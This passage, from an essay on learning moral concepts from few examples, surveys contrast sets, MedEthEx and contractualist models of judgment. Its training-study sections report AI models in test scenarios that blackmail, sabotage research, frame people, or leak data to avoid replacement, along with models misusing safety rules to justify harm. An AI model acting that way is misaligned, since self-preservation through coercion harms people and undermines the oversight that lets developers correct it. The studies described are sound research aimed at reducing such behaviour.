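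Separate thresholds cause a similar problem. If each of the 10,000 combinations of factors in the harm example has its own limit, even a learner that asks good questions has to ask about every one. If the factors simply add up, choosing cases helps much more. To estimate six independent numbers to within a thousandth each, a learner needs at least 60 yes-or-no answers, and a good set of questions might not need many more.

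The clearest success in using chosen questions to learn a moral concept is the study in which online workers compared imaginary algorithms and their answers pointed to statistical parity. The researchers had already written a short list of fairness measures, so they only had to use the answers to select one.

### Pairs that differ in one fact

A teacher who knows where the line is can teach it with fewer cases than even the best questioner needs to find it. If the learner already knows that keeping more money is never more acceptable, two cases are enough, such as "keeping $1.20 is fine" and "keeping $1.21 is wrong". This pair is a contrast set, a group of nearly identical cases whose correct labels differ.

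Contrast sets also help with facts that don't lie on a scale. A learner might see two cases side by side with different labels, one in which someone borrows a friendly neighbour's ladder and one in which they borrow it the day after he refused. The learner then has good reason to think that the refusal matters.

The best-known experiments on training with such pairs are about language, not morality. In 2020, Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton had people edit film reviews just enough to turn praise into criticism or the reverse. A small neural network trained on ordinary reviews got 79% of new ordinary reviews right but only 56% of edited ones, little better than guessing. Training on both kinds raised accuracy to about 82% on ordinary reviews and 92% on edited ones. The large gain on edited reviews may partly reflect the editors' habits, because the same editing process produced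 both the training and test examples.

Other results were worse. Also in 2020, William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman trained models on contrast sets to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models generalised no better than those trained on a similar amount of ordinary data, and sometimes did worse on difficult examples. Nitish Joshi and He He later traced failures of this kind to a lack of variety in the edits. If nearly every edit makes a theft innocent by adding the owner's permission, a model will learn to look for permission and may overlook duress or an honest mistake.

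There is less evidence about moral contrast sets. Guarini's extra verdicts on incomplete cases helped his networks learn but also gave them more data. The justice items in ETHICS come in groups of similar claims with different labels. To find out whether this grouping helps, researchers would have to train another model on the same number of unrelated claims.

### A principle learned from four dilemmas

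A teacher can restrict the kind of rule the learner looks for instead of choosing better cases. Anderson, Anderson and Armen tried this in 2006 with MedEthEx, a program that learns how to rank a doctor's duties when they conflict. In its cases, a patient refuses treatment, and the doctor must either accept this or try again to change the patient's mind. The decision involves three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. These duties can combine in 18 ways, depending on how far each option satisfies or violates them.

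The program needed experts' verdicts on only four of the 18 cases. It used inductive logic programming, which searches for if-then rules that fit labelled examples. Under the rule it found, the doctor should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would violate the duty to avoid harm or seriously violate the duty to do good. A doctor would therefore argue with a patient who refuses a life-saving injection out of panic, but not with one who refuses it because of a settled religious belief. The rule also covered the other 14 cases.

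The program could learn from four labeled cases only because the researchers had already decided which duties matter, how to score them and what form a rule could take. A learner that treated the 18 cases as unrelated would have 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible rules, and four labels would still leave 16,384. Someone also had to judge that panic makes a refusal less than fully autonomous, which is the kind of judgment that McDowell thinks requires moral understanding. The system therefore shows that a few examples can teach a program how to rank familiar duties in one kind of dilemma, but not that they can teach it what autonomy is. Learning from a few examples also saves little effort here, since a hospital could ask an ethicist about all 18 cases.

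Later researchers kept the approach. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019) recommends inductive logic programming for ethics because training examples are scarce there and people can read the resulting rules as explanations. Anderson and Anderson built a more general system, GenEth, which develops principles through a dialogue with ethicists. They used it in several domains and checked the results with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. The dialogue lets ethicists correct the program as it learns, but they still have to describe each dilemma in terms it can use.

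### Training on reasons

A label shows the learner that an act is wrong but leaves it to guess why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether training works better when the examples include reasons. They used Claude Sonnet 4. In three fictional tests, this model could protect itself or advance its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time on average.

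The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always resisted the temptation, but this reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. They then generated new answers with an extra instruction, for instance to be honest, act openly and leave important decisions to humans, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant resisted temptation in these answers too, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of its choice. This discussion was part of the answer itself, because the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning. After training on the best set of these answers, the model misbehaved about 3% of the time.

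Increasing this dataset from about 29 million to 85 million tokens (words or parts of words) brought the rate down to about 1%. Another dataset achieved the same improvement with only 3 million tokens, although it looked much less like the tests. In it, the assistant advised users who faced ethical dilemmas but never faced one itself. The model trained on it also did better on a broader check for misbehaviour than the models trained on scenarios close to the tests. As with the training on beneficial traits, good behaviour spread well beyond the training situations.

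The advice may have worked so well partly because it was more varied. The researchers based the dilemmas on different parts of the constitution, a document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, whereas the other scenarios all had a similar structure. Another comparison tests the answers' importance better. When the researchers skipped the last step in preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%. But rewriting an answer can change what it recommends as well as how it explains the recommendation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons either.

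This also isn't few-shot learning in the usual sense, since 3 million tokens is roughly two million words. The model probably didn't need to learn what blackmail is. In one example from the tests, a model wrote that using a man's affair as leverage could count as blackmail, and did it anyway. The experiments therefore show that reasons can help a model act on moral distinctions it already has, but not that reasons can replace the examples needed to learn a new one.

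### Reasons that come before the examples

A learner may also learn more from examples if it already knows what they are meant to illustrate. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested this with preferences about cheese. They trained two copies of the pretrained model Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained why an AI would prefer, for example, cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies then had identical fine-tuning on conversations expressing those preferences.

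The first copy then preferred affordable options in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second gave more pro-American answers to economic and cultural questions. The cheese examples fitted both values, just as the three thefts fitted several rules, and the documents determined which value the model learned. But copies given the documents without the cheese fine-tuning showed the intended values less strongly.

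This is close to what the selection view predicts. Llama had probably learned about both affordability and America in pretraining, so the documents could show it which idea the examples were about. Li and colleagues didn't try to teach Llama a value that depended on an unfamiliar concept.

The researchers also tried the method on a more serious problem, in which an AI agent that handles a company's email learns that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. They wrote documents explaining, for example, why fear of being shut down can distort judgment. They then fine-tuned the models on short conversations that showed the intended behaviour. The table compares the results with those from fine-tuning without the documents, on similar conversations that included written-out reasoning.

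| Model | Misbehaviour before | Conversations with reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

With the documents, the models did about as well as models trained on 40 to 60 times as many conversations without reasoning. When the comparison was with conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B needed about a tenth as many. This advantage disappeared with the largest sets of conversations, because Qwen3-32B behaved well almost all the time with or without the documents. Explanations can therefore replace many examples when examples are scarce, though here the explanations ran to 41 million tokens.

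Some of the benefit may come from detail of any kind. Li and colleagues started with five rules, then either explained the reasons for them or added more specific rules of about the same total length. Both versions improved behaviour, but the explanations did more to stop models from misusing a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the explanations. McDowell would expect bare rules to be open to such misuse, since he thinks a rule can't settle how to apply it.

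Kutasov and colleagues had similar success with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The stories could show a character's reasons as well as its actions, but the researchers don't know whether this is why they worked. Any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have had the same effect.

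### Working out what people would agree to

A learner with a procedure for reaching verdicts may not need examples of each new kind of case. Contractualists believe that the right arrangement is one the people it affects would agree to. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues propose that much of human moral judgment is an attempt to predict such agreements without spending too much effort. Most of the time, people follow rules, which are easy to apply and usually lead to something everyone could accept. They can also imagine how a negotiation would go, which the researchers call virtual bargaining, or ask what would happen if everybody did the same.

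Levine and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, an idea from economics, to work out what people would agree to. Each person's gain is measured against having no agreement, and the solution is the arrangement for which the product of these gains is largest. In their example, two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person creates the most value, $20, but the first person gains nothing, so the product is zero. If each gets five, the gains are $5 and $10, and the product is 50, which is the highest possible.

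The theory predicts that people rely less on rules when a case is unusual, when the stakes are high or when they expect to benefit from negotiating again. Imagining a negotiation takes more effort than applying a rule, so it is worthwhile only if it is likely to improve the result enough to justify the extra effort.

*When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested virtual bargaining with a situation participants had probably never met. A wealthy stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the house blue or cutting down a tree. The researchers asked 360 people whether Hank could accept. For most of them, the offer was between $100 and $1 million. Another 100 people said how much they would want to be paid to let someone do the same things to their own property.

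Participants were more likely to let Hank accept the stranger's offer when it was larger, and less likely when people would want a lot of money to put up with the damage. A strict rule against interfering with other people's property predicts neither effect. When the researchers asked how much Hank should pay the neighbour, many people chose half of the offer. The other answers tended to match the compensation people had said they would want, as long as the offer was large enough to cover it.

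Someone who only wanted to do the most good might also let Hank take the money, so a second study gave participants the option of donating it to charity. This time Hank could paint the house of a stranger, Steve, for $1 million. He had also read about Carol, whose house someone had repainted by accident. Of 163 participants, 42% said Hank should accept and pay only Steve, and 2% said he should accept and donate the money. Nobody said he should pay only Carol, although her house had been repainted too. These answers make sense if participants were thinking about what Steve would agree to in return for the use of his house.

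But another 42% said that Hank should refuse. In the first study, 59.7% of participants rejected every case they saw. This suggests that many people followed the rule about property even in a situation it wasn't designed for. Virtual bargaining explains how the others could judge the case without similar examples.

### The procedure in language models

The same approach could help a language model interpret a rule. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a road sign that says "emergency vehicles only". A model that knows why people would agree to this rule can judge two cases without labelled examples of either: medical staff may drive through in an ordinary car if someone needs them, but an ambulance driver on a social visit may not.

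To test this idea, the researchers wrote 120 easy cases and 120 hard ones. In the easy cases, breaking a rule would bring a small benefit to the rule-breaker alone. In the hard ones, it would benefit everyone involved. In one kind of case, an AI agent has to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research partner it can't contact. Models told to follow rules did very well on the easy cases but poorly on the hard ones. When told to imagine a negotiation, they got nearly all of both right but wrote much longer answers. Models allowed to choose between the two methods had results in between. They mostly used rules for easy cases and imagined a negotiation more often for hard ones.

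These scores show that models can carry out the procedure, but not that its verdicts are right. The researchers labelled the cases themselves, and used the outcome of an ideal agreement as the correct answer. Someone who thinks an AI should never open a protected file without permission would count many of the "correct" answers as mistakes. In every case where only the rule-breaker stood to gain, the gain was small, so the test doesn't show how models would judge cases where one person could gain a great deal at another's expense.

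### Where the procedure runs out

Fairness is a harder test. Suppose Maya and Tom can earn 12 coins together by working equally hard. If they can't agree on how to share the money, Maya can earn 4 coins elsewhere and Tom can earn nothing. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains compared with no agreement, so it gives Maya 8 coins and Tom 4. Each then gains 4, for a product of 16, while equal shares would give gains of 2 and 6, for a product of 12. Merit supported the same division when Maya did twice the work, but here she gets more only because she has a better alternative. If Tom is poorer, need would support giving him the larger share.

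Levine, Chater and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A worker with no better option may agree to terrible pay, and many people would still call the arrangement wrong. They suggest that people might agree on more equal rules if they were negotiating about many situations at once, sometimes from a strong position and sometimes from a weak one. But the learner has to know which negotiation to imagine. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, similarly object that the theory doesn't say enough about how people choose between competing principles such as equity, equality and need, which a learner struggles to infer from examples of fair divisions.

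Mullen and Bauman also point out that people are bad at imagining negotiations, since they overestimate how fair their own position is and how much others will agree with it. Hank might sincerely believe that his neighbour would love a blue house, especially with $1 million at stake. A learner that uses this procedure therefore has to judge accurately what other people want and keep its own interests from distorting that judgment.

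Harm poses another difficulty, because the Nash solution measures gains from a baseline, which is what happens if the parties don't agree. When an aunt is deciding whether to stop paying her nephew's rent, the result depends on whether the baseline is that she keeps paying or that she stops. The procedure can't supply this baseline, so a learner that doesn't know which baseline to use when judging harm won't know which to use in the Nash solution either.

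Some moral judgments may not be about agreements. Levine, Chater and colleagues say that their theory doesn't explain why people condemn acts without victims, or why parents feel a duty to provide for their children. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that they understate the problem, because the theory also has trouble with judgments about animals and people who are not yet born. In their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine and colleagues use the criticisms to revise the theory and clarify its limits. The evidence for the procedure is strongest in cases about property, where the owner could have given permission if anyone had been able to ask. Animals can't negotiate, so children need some other kind of lesson to learn not to hurt them.
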